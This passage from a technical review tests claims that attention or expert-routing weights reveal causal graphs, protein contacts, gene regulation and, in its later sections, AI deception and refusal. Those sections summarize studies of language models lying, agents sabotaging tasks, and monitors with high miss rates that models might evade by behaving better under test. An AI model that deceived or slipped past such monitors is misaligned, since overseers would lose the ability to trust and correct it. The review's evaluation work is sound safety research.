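Whether attention recovers a causal graph also depends on what the model predicts. In financial markets, one asset may affect how much another fluctuates without changing its average return. Muhammad and colleagues simulated data with only such links. They measured recovery with AUROC, the probability that a true edge scores higher than a false one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. A model trained to predict averages scored 0.521, while one that also predicted the variance scored 1.000.

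In *Causal Discovery with Inverted Self-attention for Multivariate Time Series*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace the softmax with a function that can set weights to exactly zero. They add up the weights during training, keep the largest, and shuffle each proposed cause to see whether predictions get worse. The method's F1 scores on four datasets ranged from 0.586 to 0.857, each about 0.03 to 0.06 above those of PCMCI, an older method based on independence tests. The shuffling test shows that the model uses a series, but a series that only shares a hidden cause with the target would also pass.

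In *Transforming Causality*, Huang, Yao and Divakaran (2025) let users forbid false links, such as one from ice cream sales to drownings. They keep separate tokens for sources and targets because, even if a link from series 1 to series 3 is blocked in every layer, information could otherwise travel from series 1 to series 2 in one layer and on to series 3 in the next. They report that F1 scores improved by 12.8% over competing methods and that 98.9% of the lags were correct, but users can forbid only the false links they recognize.

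| Method | Source of the graph | Hidden common causes | Time order and lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues | First-layer attention | None | Parents come earlier, at any distance |
| Rohekar and colleagues | Partial correlations from last-layer attention | Allowed, with some edges left undetermined | No order needed |
| Wang and colleagues | Gradients | Only if they create no false dependence | No effects within a time step; window covers every lag |
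| Muhammad and colleagues | Learned gates | None | No effects within a time step; limited lag |
| Liu and colleagues | Sparse attention, then shuffling | No specific safeguard | No effects within a time step; ten-step window |
| Huang and colleagues | Gradients | User forbids false links | Past predicts future; gradients give the lag |

### What the benchmarks measure

Several of these methods have AUROC scores on CausalTime, a benchmark based on recordings of air quality, traffic and medical data:

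| Method | Air quality | Traffic | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCMCI | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Transformer with gradients (Wang and colleagues) | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Small ordinary network with gradients (Wang and colleagues) | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Learned gates, averages only (Muhammad and colleagues) | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Learned gates, with variance (Muhammad and colleagues) | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
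| JRNGC, which penalizes a forecaster's gradients | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The ordinary network, which has no attention, beat the Transformer on two of the three datasets. That fits the theorem, which requires only a good predictor. Muhammad and colleagues report the best result on traffic, but on this benchmark they did not compare against JRNGC, which scored slightly higher.

These scores also come from partly artificial data, because CausalTime uses neural networks to generate new series from real observations (*TimeGraph*, 2025). *TimeGraph* also warns that graphs drawn from expert knowledge for real data often reflect a consensus that nobody can verify objectively. *CausalRivers* (2025) tested methods on a large collection of real river data and found that simple strategies could still work where many causal discovery methods struggled. Hidden common causes are hard to avoid in this setting,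 since rain over a whole region can raise several rivers at once.

Even a correct graph would not give the size of an effect. According to *Composable Causality* (2026), no earlier time-series benchmark included the true outcomes under alternative treatments, so the paper adds simulated data for testing estimates of treatment effects. A method could therefore score very well on the older benchmarks even if no one had checked whether it can predict how an interest rate rise would affect inflation.

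## Test the weights against independent measurements: proteins and genes

Biologists can check some claims about attention against measurements that don't involve the model. They can determine a protein's structure and see which of its parts touch, or turn down one gene in living cells and measure how the activity of other genes changes. Attention in a few selected heads agrees well with the protein measurements. Attention has so far added almost nothing to what simple statistics show about genes.

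### Why touching amino acids change together

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, with a different letter for each of the 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that brings together amino acids from distant parts of the chain. Two amino acids are in contact if they lie within 8 angstroms (0.8 nanometers) of each other in the folded protein. Researchers also require a minimum separation along the chain, from 6 to 24 positions in the studies below, because neighbors in the chain are close in space anyway.

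Contact between two positions in a protein affects how they evolve. Suppose a positively charged lysine (K) at position 10 touches a negatively charged glutamate (E) at position 80. If a mutation turns the lysine into a second glutamate, the two negative charges repel each other and the protein may no longer fold. Another mutation, from glutamate to lysine at position 80, can repair the damage. Among related proteins from many species, half might then have K at position 10 and E at position 80, and the other half the reverse. Each position alone is equally likely to be K or E, but knowing one tells you the other, so they share one bit of mutual information.

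Classical methods align many related sequences, with one column per position, and look for columns that vary together. If position 10 touches 80 and 80 touches 120, then 10 and 120 will also vary together, like the ends of the three-bit chain. To remove such indirect links, the methods invert the covariance matrix of the columns or fit a Potts model, which describes the alignment using direct couplings between pairs of positions.

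A protein language model trains on amino acid sequences alone, usually by predicting hidden amino acids. If positions 10 and 80 are in contact in the folded protein, knowing the amino acid at position 80 can help the model predict the one at position 10. Attention to contacts should therefore lower the loss, even though the loss doesn't include structure.

### Heads that point at contacts

Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020), in *BERTology Meets Biology*, compared attention with measured structures in five protein language models. For each head, they calculated what share of the amino acid pairs with an attention weight above 0.3 were in contact. The share was 63.2% in the best head of one model, compared with 1.3% among all pairs in the data. The best heads of the other four models reached 44.5% to 58.5%. These shares are far too high to result from picking the best of several hundred heads.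 The researchers also corrected for the number of heads and compared the results with shuffled attention weights.

The 1.3% baseline is easy to beat. Contacts are more common between positions fairly close in the chain, so a head that always attended seven positions ahead would probably exceed it. The 63.2% also doesn't show how many of the contacts the head finds, since a head with few weights above 0.3 could miss most of them. Vig and colleagues call their analysis "purely associative".

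Thorstenson (2026, *Protein contacts are already in the attention*) tested whether attention could predict which amino acids touch in unfamiliar proteins. The method ranks all 660 heads of ESM-2, a protein language model, by how well each one finds these contacts in ten proteins with known structures, then averages the weights of the ten best heads. For a new protein of 200 amino acids, it picks the 100 highest-scoring pairs at least 24 positions apart. Its precision is the share of those pairs that touch.

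The main competing method was a perturbation method from Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*. It replaces each amino acid with each of the 19 alternatives and records how much the model's predictions change at all the other positions. If changing position 10 strongly affects the prediction at position 80, the pair gets a high score.

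To find proteins that ESM-2 had not seen, Thorstenson started with 553 structures published after the model's training data and discarded those whose sequences resembled any in a large protein database. Only 56 remained, and 39 of them were long enough. Ten served to choose the heads and 29 to test them:

| Method | Proteins with known structure used | Precision on the 29 test proteins |
|---|---|---|
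| Average of all 660 heads | 0 | 0.163 |
| Average of the heads in the last ten layers | 0 | 0.303 |
| Perturbation | 0 | 0.369 |
| Best single head | 10 | 0.396 |
| Average of the ten best heads | 10 | 0.459 |
| Regression on all heads | 50 | 0.457 |

The ten heads beat perturbation by nine points and needed one run of the model, compared with about 3,800 for a protein of 200 amino acids. Some of that advantage comes from the ten known structures, which the perturbation method doesn't use. The average of all the heads was right only 16% of the time, so it would be wrong to say that ESM-2's attention in general shows contacts. The few heads that do were identified using measured structures.

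Both methods had scored much higher on an older benchmark, with 0.762 for the ten heads and 0.733 for perturbation. The drops of 30 and 36 points suggest that part of the earlier success came from proteins similar to those in the training data. Thorstenson treats the drops as an upper bound on that effect, since the new proteins may also be harder. The filter could still understate the effect of familiarity, because proteins with different sequences can have the same fold.

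The ten-head average also beat perturbation in three other models, by 5.9 to 9.4 points, but every test used the same 29 proteins, so these results are not independent confirmations. In ProGen2, which predicts the next amino acid from the earlier ones, the average reached only 0.112 on the older benchmark. It failed in both versions of ProGen2, so the result may be limited to models that read a protein in both directions.

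### Renaming the amino acids

A correct contact map shows that the model's output matches the real protein. Many researchers also conclude that the model has learned to find contacts the way classical methods do, from positions that vary together. Batra and Keluskar (2026) devised a test of this conclusion in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*.

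They replaced each amino acid's letter with another, using the same replacements in every sequence. In the earlier example, K might become W and E might become P. Half of the proteins would then have W and P at the two positions, and the other half would have P and W. The positions would still share exactly one bit, so a method that uses only this kind of statistic must return the same contacts.

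For the inverse-covariance method, the proof takes a few lines. Let $Y$ be the alignment written as zeros and ones, with 21 columns for each position, one per amino acid and one for a gap. Renaming reorders those columns, which amounts to multiplying $Y$ by a permutation matrix $Q$. The covariance matrix $C$ becomes $Q^\top C Q$, and since $Q^\top Q = I$,

$$(Q^\top C Q+\lambda I)^{-1}=Q^\top (C+\lambda I)^{-1}Q$$

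The constant $\lambda$ keeps the inversion stable. The score for two positions comes from the sum of the squared entries in their 21-by-21 block, after subtracting averages. Reordering the rows and columns of a block doesn't change that sum, so every score stays the same. The proof requires $\lambda$ to be the same for all amino acids and gaps to keep their symbol. When Batra and Keluskar broke either condition, the scores changed.

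They then gave renamed proteins to the language models and measured the overlap, meaning the share of a model's original top contacts that it still predicted:

| Model | Any amino acid can replace any other | Only similar amino acids replace each other |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, perturbation method | 0.015 | 0.655 |
| ESM-2, trained contact predictor | 0.028 | 0.793 |
| MSA Transformer, which reads a whole alignment | 0.147 | 0.536 |
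| AMPLIFY, perturbation method | 0.056 | 0.414 |
| Inverse covariance | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the protein ubiquitin, ESM-2's precision fell from 0.737 to 0.053, while the classical method stayed at 0.316. The number of changed positions doesn't explain the drop. In cytochrome c, swaps among similar amino acids changed 76 of 104 positions and preserved about 70% of the contacts, but random substitutions at the same 76 positions preserved about 1%. In protein G, however, swaps among similar amino acids preserved only 7%.

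Batra and Keluskar tested ESM-2's own contact predictor, which its developers had trained on the model's attention matrices, but not Thorstenson's average of ten heads. The predictor's failure suggests that the ten heads would fail too. In a third test, ESM-2's predictions of the effects of mutations also lost a lot of accuracy after random renaming, and less after swaps among similar amino acids.

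On natural proteins, a model that recognizes familiar letters and one that calculates from covariation could produce the same correct map, so comparing the map with a measured structure can't show which kind of model produced it. Renaming the letters can distinguish the two models because they should then produce different maps.

### Whether the renaming test is fair

Unfamiliarity alone does not seem to explain the fall in overlap, although renamed proteins look like nothing in the training data and almost any neural network might do badly on them. Batra and Keluskar measured unfamiliarity by how much the model's average log-probability for the amino acids fell. Unfamiliarity stopped rising once six kinds of amino acid had new letters, but the overlap kept falling, from 0.354 with six to 0.015 with all 20. When they swapped similar amino acids, unfamiliarity kept rising while the overlap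 stayed above 0.65.

This answers only part of the objection. Unfamiliarity and overlap were still strongly correlated, at −0.70. The measure may also have leveled off because a model that already predicts badly at every position can't do much worse.

The comparison with classical methods is also uneven. Researchers fit a new Potts model to the renamed alignment, but ESM-2 receives one protein at a time, so it has no alignment from which to calculate statistics. It must rely on whatever it learned about covariation during training, when the proteins had their original letters. ESM-2 could therefore have learned the same statistics as a Potts model and still fail the test, because it cannot apply them to renamed proteins. A new model trained from scratch on renamed proteins should do about as well as the original, since the letters mean nothing before training. MSA Transformer is a better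 comparison because it receives the whole renamed alignment, and it kept only 15% of its contacts.

A real molecule with the renamed sequence would probably not fold like ubiquitin, so even a model that captured the chemistry perfectly should predict a different map. The test shows that these models don't rely on covariation alone, but not what else they use.

Other experiments make it unlikely that ESM-2 has learned chemistry. Zhang and colleagues studied 18 shortened versions of human proteins that lack part of a folded region and probably don't fold properly. ESMFold, a structure predictor built on ESM-2, usually gave them nearly the same shape as the matching part of the full protein. For a version of myoglobin that lacks two helices, its prediction differed from the original by only 0.81 angstroms on average, leaving a water-repelling surface exposed where the helices would have been.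 Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 looks up stored pairs of short segments that tend to touch.

In *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, Nainani, Reimer and colleagues intervened inside ESM-2 as it processed two proteins whose amino acids were mostly hidden. In one protein, revealing two more amino acids raised the score for recovered contacts from 0.02 to 0.58. They traced the increase to features in an early layer that respond to short patterns, such as an isoleucine two positions ahead. Those features influence later ones that respond to whole families of protein regions. This is consistent with a model that recognizes what it has seen before. However, recognizing a family is different from looking up pairs of segments, and two proteins are too few to show which is more common.

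The ten heads therefore support a claim about structure, with a known error rate, but not the claim that ESM-2 works like a Potts model.

### Attention between genes

Some genes produce proteins that make other genes more or less active. Biologists can estimate how active each gene is in a single cell by counting copies of its RNA. Geneformer is a Transformer trained on such counts from about 30 million cells, with genes in place of words. People have interpreted its attention weights as a map of which genes regulate which.

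In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) compared these weights with results from experiments that turned down one gene at a time. The main test used 280 such knockdowns in K562, a human leukemia cell line. For each knockdown, Kendiukhov ranked about 2,000 other genes by the attention weight linking them to the knocked-down gene, then used AUROC to measure how well the ranking separated the genes whose activity changed from the rest.

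Attention scored 0.704, almost the same as a plain correlation between the two genes' activity in untreated cells (0.703). Ranking genes by their variance, regardless of which gene was knocked down, scored 0.881.

Such a crude score works because some genes respond to almost any disturbance, and changes may also be easier to detect in very active genes. Suppose one gene changes after 60 of the 280 knockdowns and another after only two. Ranking the first above the second will usually be right, whichever gene the biologists knocked down. Variance can pick out these responsive genes without indicating what regulates them, so an AUROC of 0.70 no longer looks like evidence of regulation once it is compared with the result from variance alone.

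### What attention adds

A weak score can still be useful if it contains something that the stronger one lacks. Kendiukhov therefore trained a classifier on three properties of each gene: its average activity, its variance, and how often its count was zero. A second classifier also received the attention weight. The added value is

$$\Delta=\text{AUROC}(\text{gene properties}+\text{attention})-\text{AUROC}(\text{gene properties})$$

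The first classifier scored 0.895, and $\Delta$ was −0.0004. Adding correlation instead changed the score by −0.002. The data contained 559,720 gene pairs, enough to detect a difference of 0.005. The result was similar when the test set contained only genes the classifier had not seen, and with a more flexible classifier.

Kendiukhov also matched each gene that changed with five similar genes that didn't. Attention still scored 0.609 within these groups, somewhat better than chance, but adding it to the gene properties again improved nothing. These findings are a little hard to reconcile. The matching may have been imperfect, or attention weights for different knocked-down genes may not be on the same scale, so a classifier that pools all the knockdowns could miss a signal within each one.

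In RPE1, a line of cells from the retina, attention clearly beat correlation:

| Score | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.748 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance alone | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three gene properties | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Added value of attention | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

In RPE1, attention did better than correlation, but variance alone did better than attention there too. Someone who tested only RPE1, and only against correlation, could have reported a success. After matching, attention fell to 0.568 and correlation to 0.561. Kendiukhov concludes that in RPE1, attention is mainly a better stand-in for the properties of single genes. The choice of layer also matters, since the RPE1 figure comes from layer 15. In layer 13, which produced the K562 figure, the advantage over correlation was only 0.036. In a third experiment, which increased gene activity in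 K562 cells instead of reducing it, attention scored 0.55 and correlation 0.65.

The weights still contain some information about regulation. In layer 15, they distinguished known regulatory pairs in a database from other pairs with an AUROC of 0.75, and 97% of the association remained after Kendiukhov controlled for correlation between the genes. Only 175 of the database's pairs were available for this check. Still, the result fits poorly with the claim in the paper's title that attention captures co-expression. A supplementary note states more carefully that attention reflects real biology but adds nothing to the properties of single genes for predicting the effects of a knockdown.

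### Removing the "regulatory" heads

Kendiukhov also ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well they matched the database and removed the top-ranked ones. Removing 5, 10, 20 or 50 of them left the AUROC between 0.701 and 0.704. Removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, and Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones. But removing 50 random heads lowered it by only 0.0002, so the drop with 20 probably depended on which heads were chosen.

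A more serious problem is that the outcome measure appears to be the AUROC of the attention weights themselves, taken from layer 13. Removing components that come after layer 13's attention can't change those weights. Accordingly, removing every head in layer 14 or the feed-forward blocks of layers 13 to 15 changed the AUROC by exactly zero, while removing the feed-forward block in layer 8 lowered it. The match with known regulation is strongest in late layers, so many of the supposedly regulatory heads may have been unable to affect the result.

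When Kendiukhov replaced the attention of selected heads with uniform weights, disrupting the "regulatory" heads changed Geneformer's own output about 23 times as much as disrupting the same number of random heads. Removing these heads did not harm the predictions from attention, but this doesn't show that Geneformer can do without them.

The added-value test doesn't have this problem and is the stronger evidence. Its main weakness is that it lacks a positive control, a method known to recover regulation, which could show whether the test can detect it. Kendiukhov acknowledges this and says no such method exists for the whole genome. A knockdown also affects genes indirectly. If gene A regulates B and B regulates C, turning down A may change C, so even a perfect map of direct regulation wouldn't score 1. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) uses synthetic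 data because the true network is often unknown for real cells. It also notes that in recent benchmarks, models of this kind did not consistently beat simpler methods at predicting the effects of such experiments.

### Why proteins and genes came out differently

Protein researchers have long had a correction for the problem that variance exposed. Some positions get high scores with every other position, so researchers subtract the score that the two positions' averages would predict:

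$$S'_{ij}=S_{ij}-\frac{\bar S_i\,\bar S_j}{\bar S}$$

Here $\bar S_i$ is position $i$'s average score and $\bar S$ is the average over all pairs. If two positions average 0.2 and 0.3 and the overall average is 0.1, the expected score for the pair is 0.6, so an actual score of 0.7 is only slightly higher than expected. Thorstenson found that leaving out this correction changed precision by less than half a point. The predicted contacts must therefore come mostly from information about pairs, whereas the results on the knockdown data come mostly from properties of single genes.

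A protein's structure shows all its contacts at once, while a gene knockdown mixes direct and indirect effects. Regulation also has a direction, unlike physical contact, and a hidden common cause can make two genes look linked when neither regulates the other.

Part of the contrast may come from how the researchers used attention. Thorstenson chose ten heads with the help of known structures, and an average over all the heads would have looked like a failure. Kendiukhov mainly compared whole layers, although single heads' scores for matching the database ranged from 0.34 to 0.75. A closer parallel to Thorstenson's method would be to choose heads using some knockdown results and test them on others, with the gene properties as the baseline.

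### Using the same tests on other gating weights

These checks don't depend on biology. Someone who claims that expert 12's gating weights identify legal text could run all of them:

| Test | In biology | For expert 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial baseline | Rank genes by variance | Identify legal text by counting words such as "hereby" |
| Added value | Add attention to the gene properties | Add the gating weights to a classifier that already has the word counts |
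| Matched controls | Compare changed genes with similar unchanged ones | Compare contracts with equally formal texts on other subjects |
| Unseen data | Test on proteins unlike those in the training data | Test on documents written after the training data ends |
| A change that shouldn't matter | Rename the amino acids | Replace the names of the parties |

Suppose the word counts reach an AUROC of 0.93 and expert 12's weights reach 0.85. If a classifier with both also reaches 0.93, the weights carry information about legal text, but none that the word counts lack. If it reaches 0.96 on new documents, the weights add information that the word counts miss. The baseline has to suit the claim. Someone who wants to show that expert 12 responds to legal *meaning* needs to beat the word counts, but a law firm that only wants to sort its documents may not need to.

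The last test requires a reason, stated in advance, why the answer should stay the same. A contract between Smith and Jones is still a contract if the parties are renamed Okafor and Lindqvist, so a large change in routing would count against the claim. Replacing every word with an invented one would preserve the text's statistics, as renaming does for an alignment, but nobody could recognize the contract without a key. A router's failure to recognize it would therefore be little evidence of how the router handles real contracts.

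## Judge an alignment claim that rests on gating weights

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Alignment researchers want to find problems that a model's answers don't reveal, and some look for evidence in gating weights. They might claim that routing shows a model knows a step in its reasoning is wrong, that certain experts carry its safety behavior, or that an attention head detects deception. These claims need the same checks as a claim about legal text, but mistakes can do more harm because a developer might rely on a mistaken claim when deciding to release a model.

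### Whether routing shows that a model knows a step is wrong

*RouteVerify* is the most thorough test of the claim about wrong steps. It uses 290 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems. The two solutions in a pair are identical until the step where one contains its first error. Nine mixture-of-experts models read each solution up to that step and judged whether the step was correct. They were right 57% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

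The routing contains information about correctness that can help an observer spot errors. In the eight models with recorded routing, a linear probe on the router's scores separated wrong steps from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88. A classifier given only the step's words scored about 0.74, although in a separate comparison for Qwen3 the words predicted correctness as well as the routing did.

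To find out whether the model itself uses this information, the researchers recorded the router's scores on one solution and inserted them while the model judged another, whose text stayed the same. They measured the judgment by a margin $M$, the log-probability per token of the answer "incorrect" minus that of "correct". Let $C$ be the correct solution in a pair, $E$ the wrong one, and $C\leftarrow E$ the correct one with the wrong one's routing. The effect of swapping is

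$$T=\tfrac12\Big(\big[M(C\leftarrow E)-M(C)\big]-\big[M(E\leftarrow C)-M(E)\big]\Big)$$

A positive $T$ means that the judgments moved on average toward the label of the solution that supplied the routing. When the researchers swapped routing in every expert layer and every token of the step, $T$ was positive in all nine models and exceeded the effect of equally large random changes, though only barely in OLMoE. The swaps reversed 6% to 23% of the judgments, compared with 3% to 11% for the random changes.

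A swap can still produce a positive $T$ just by making the model less confident overall. Suppose the margins are −2 for the correct solution and +2 for the wrong one, and the swap shrinks them to −1 and +1. Then $T$ is 1, even though no information about correctness has passed from one solution to the other. In the real models, the swaps shrank the average gap between the two margins to between 33% and 66% of its original size, as a general loss of confidence would.

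The researchers therefore also kept one solution $r$ fixed and gave it routing from two solutions to a different problem, a wrong one $E'$ and a correct one $C'$:

$$D=M(r\leftarrow E')-M(r\leftarrow C')$$

General confusion affects both terms, so it cancels out. If the routing carried correctness into the judgment, $D$ should be positive. With routing replaced in a single layer, the confidence interval for $D$ included zero in all nine models. With routing replaced in all layers, $D$ was reliably positive only in GPT-OSS-20B, at 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.12), and the researchers did not correct for testing nine models. In six models, the upper end of the interval was below 15% of $T$. The interval for Gemma 4 ran from −0.01 to 0.45, so a moderate effect remains possible in that model.

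Unlike the gene-knockdown study, this one has a positive control. When the researchers replaced the hidden state after a single layer, rather than the routing, $D$ was positive for both correct and wrong solutions in eight of the nine models. Replacing the experts' combined output gave the same result in five. The test can therefore detect correctness when it is transferred. However, correct and wrong solutions also differ in wording, which may explain about two thirds of the hidden-state effect in OLMoE.

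Routing predicts whether a step is wrong, and changing the routing changes the model's judgment, but in most of these models that change doesn't seem to follow correctness. Saying "the routing shows that the model knows" blurs this distinction. The researchers set aside another 290 pairs, so they could repeat the test on unused data.

### Experts for refusal and for faithfulness to a source

In studies of experts, "faithful" often describes an answer that follows a document the user supplied, even where the document contradicts what the model learned in training. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, looked for experts related to this behavior. They gave models the same questions with and without a passage containing the answer and compared how often each expert ran on the words of the question. They then made the router avoid the experts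 that ran more often without the passage.

Deactivating 500 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B increased the share of faithful answers on all five other benchmarks. The share rose from 28% to 45% on documents that contradict each other and from 81% to 97% on MQuake, a set of altered facts. The score on a control test of ordinary reading comprehension stayed at 95%. The gains were less consistent in OLMoE, where the MQuake score fell from 97% to 94%.

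The reading test shows that the model still worked, but not that these 500 experts differ from any other 500. A comparison of two selection methods is better evidence that they do. Choosing 500 experts by odds ratio, instead of by difference in rates, left the MQuake score at 82%, so the choice of experts mattered. However, MQuake was also one of the test benchmarks, so its 97% may be slightly optimistic. The 500 experts are 8% of the model, which is a rather imprecise location.

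To study refusal, Fayyaz and colleagues compared routing on two replies to the same harmful request, one that refused and one that complied. The experts they linked to refusal and to faithfulness were concentrated in the middle layers. But the refusals were stock sentences, so some of the "refusal" experts may just respond to words such as "sorry".

Routing that depends on a request's subject can also be mistaken for a safety behavior. *RARE* (2026) reports that routing differed much less between refusing and complying with the same request than between different requests. Translation, coding and harmful requests formed separate groups, and requests within a task had similar routing whether or not their wording led the model to refuse. An expert that runs more on harmful requests than on harmless ones may therefore be responding to their subject.

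In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) conclude that refusal is spread unevenly through the three models they studied and lies partly outside the experts. Choosing "safety experts" by routing counts located refusal better than choosing experts at random in only one of the three models. These experts also looked more distinctive than they were because the counts included only the top expert for each token. Most of the apparent concentration disappeared when the researchers counted every expert that ran.

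In *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Bai, Tong and colleagues (2025) suspected that load balancing hides experts that are good at using a document. They retrained only the routers on questions about supplied texts, then noted which experts the new routers chose most often. On a test with altered facts, the share of OLMoE's answers that were exact matches rose from 28.1% to 76.4%. Part of that gain may come from learning to answer briefly, since a correct but longer answer doesn't count as an exact match.

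Blocking the chosen experts then removed most of OLMoE's score, while blocking an equal number of the original router's top experts lowered it less. But the retrained router had learned to rely on the chosen experts, so this result is weak evidence about the original model. Routers trained on one dataset also improved results on others, which is good evidence of generalization. Still, different datasets used clearly different combinations of experts, so there may be no single group of experts for faithfulness.

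Findings like these can depend heavily on the analysis. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) registered its plan in advance and removed experts from a model with 218 billion parameters. Most of the apparent modularity disappeared when the study varied the texts, the measure and the statistical threshold, and compared the results with those for matched random experts.

### Heads for deception

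*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) makes a claim about single attention heads. It reports the effect of switching off each of the 64 heads in two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over 50 prompts. Only a few heads made a clear difference to the model's ability to lie. The model has 1,024 heads, so this comparison leaves out 960 of them. It also doesn't show that a head *detects* deception, since a head that helps the model write a lie may not respond to lies in text the model is given.

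Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, did a more careful study of four models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Without telling the models to deceive, they put them in five situations where deception gives an advantage, such as bluffing at cards or selling a car with hidden defects. To find where a model commits to deceiving, they kept its reasoning up to a given sentence and sampled 50 continuations. For example, if adding one more sentence raises the share of continuations that end in deception from 20% to 70%, the model commits to deceiving at that sentence.

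They trained classifiers on four situations to recognize such sentences and tested them on the fifth. Classifiers based on attention weights had average AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.73, while those based on words were close to chance. But attention predicted turns toward *honesty* about as well, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.71. The weights may therefore shift whenever a model reaches a decision. The classifiers also used summaries over all heads, so they don't identify a "deception head".

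In a separate experiment, Merrill and Srivastava used only the card game to select between 8 and 128 heads per model, then replaced those heads' outputs with ones from an honest continuation. In the four other situations, this lowered the probability of the deceptive sentence by 31% to 77%, depending on the model. Replacing random sets of equally many heads usually lowered it by less than 15%, but by about 27% in GPT-OSS-20B.

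The results are good evidence that the heads contribute to deceptive sentences, because the researchers tested a fixed set of heads in new situations. But a model can still deceive using different wording. When the researchers steered one model through the selected heads while it wrote freely, its rate of deception fell only from 63.0% to 51.9%. They also labeled acts without regard to intent. In a maze game, they counted any recommended move off the shortest path as deceptive, even if the model had made a mistake.

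### An invented audit

In an invented example, a team audits a model with 48 layers of 128 experts each. The team tests whether the model uses each expert at different rates in transcripts where it deceives someone and transcripts where it doesn't. About 307 of the 6,144 experts would pass $p<0.05$ by chance, so the team repeats the search with shuffled labels. One expert, number 77 in layer 30, beats the best result from every shuffle. It runs on 80% of deceptive tokens and 10% of other tokens.

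That sounds like a deception detector, but suppose only 1% of the tokens in ordinary use are deceptive. Out of 100,000 tokens, the expert runs on 800 of the 1,000 deceptive ones and on 9,900 of the 99,000 others. When it runs, the token is deceptive only 7.5% of the time:

$$\frac{0.8\times0.01}{0.8\times0.01+0.1\times0.99}\approx0.075$$

So far, the team may claim that expert 77 runs more often on deceptive tokens in these transcripts. It then makes five further checks:

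| Check | Invented result | What the team may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Three of five small models, trained with different seeds, have a matching expert | This training method can produce such an expert but doesn't always do so |
| Trivial baseline | Word counts identify deceptive transcripts with an AUROC of 0.86, and adding the expert's weights raises it to 0.89 | The weights add a little to what the words reveal |
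| Removal | Deception falls from 40% to 39% of replies, as it does without a control expert of similar weight | There is no evidence that the model relies on this expert to deceive |
| Forcing | Deception rises from 4% to 7%, as it does with another expert common in sales talk | The expert can change the output, but not in a way specific to deception |
| New prompts | When the model hides failed software tests, the expert runs on 12% of deceptive tokens and 10% of others | The association doesn't extend to this kind of deception |

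The forcing control included sales talk because most of the deceptive transcripts were sales conversations. In honest replies to the same sales prompts, the expert ran on 50% of tokens, so more than half of the difference between 10% and 80% came from the sales topic. The removal result doesn't show that the expert plays no part, because other experts may perform the same function.

An accurate description of this expert would be "runs more often in deceptive than in honest replies to sales prompts". A team that stopped after the search would probably have called it the deception expert.

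### The evidence each use needs

Even this expert could give reviewers a hint about where to look. If they read the 10,700 tokens on which it runs, they find 800 deceptive ones, compared with 107 in the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The expert needn't cause anything to be useful in this way, and its association with sales talk does little harm as long as reviewers also look elsewhere.

A monitor that raises alarms while a model is in use needs measured error rates on the kind of traffic it will see, not just a high AUROC. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe that reads hidden states for signs that an AI agent has falsified something. Its AUROC was 0.979, but at a false-alarm rate of 2% of harmless turns it caught only 56.8% of runs with falsification, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. Longer runs also have more chances for a false alarm. At 2% per turn, a harmless run of 20 turns has a 33%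 chance of at least one if errors are independent.

How far people can trust an alarm also depends on how common the problem is. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical fraud defense that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. If 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of its interventions are justified. If only 0.1% are attacks, the share falls to 8.3%, although the AUROC is the same. Developers should therefore report a monitor's precision for a range of plausible rates of the problem.

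Researchers should also state what kind of deception the monitor is meant to detect. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) examines 2,000 probes and concludes that a universal deception detector is unlikely to be the best approach. On one dataset, using a probe matched to the type of deception raised the AUROC from 0.374, which is worse than guessing, to 0.697.

The hardest claim to support is that a model lacks a harmful disposition, meaning a tendency to cause harm in some circumstances. It covers every situation the model might meet, including ones no tester has thought of. Suppose a monitor catches 57% of deceptive conversations and finds none in 10,000. At 95% confidence, the true rate of deception could still be as high as about 0.05%, or roughly 500 in a million conversations. That limit applies only to conversations like the tested ones, and a model that detects a test may behave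 better during it.

Gating weights can't rule out deception. Even if no "deception expert" runs, the model may still deceive through attention, shared experts or experts that nobody has labeled. Developers also need examples of a disposition to measure how often a monitor misses it, and the dispositions that worry them most may never have appeared.

Even finding deception doesn't show what disposition a model has. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that researchers may identify a mechanism that causes deception without knowing where the goal behind it came from. If the prompt or the surrounding software supplied the goal, the behavior isn't evidence that the model has a further goal of its own.

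A signal that misses many cases can still be worth using, because it can catch some that other methods miss. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compared probes on hidden states with other ways of catching sabotage by AI agents. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than either a separate model monitoring the agent or the agent's own reports. On Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, one probe beat the separate monitor by 25 to 28 percentage points.

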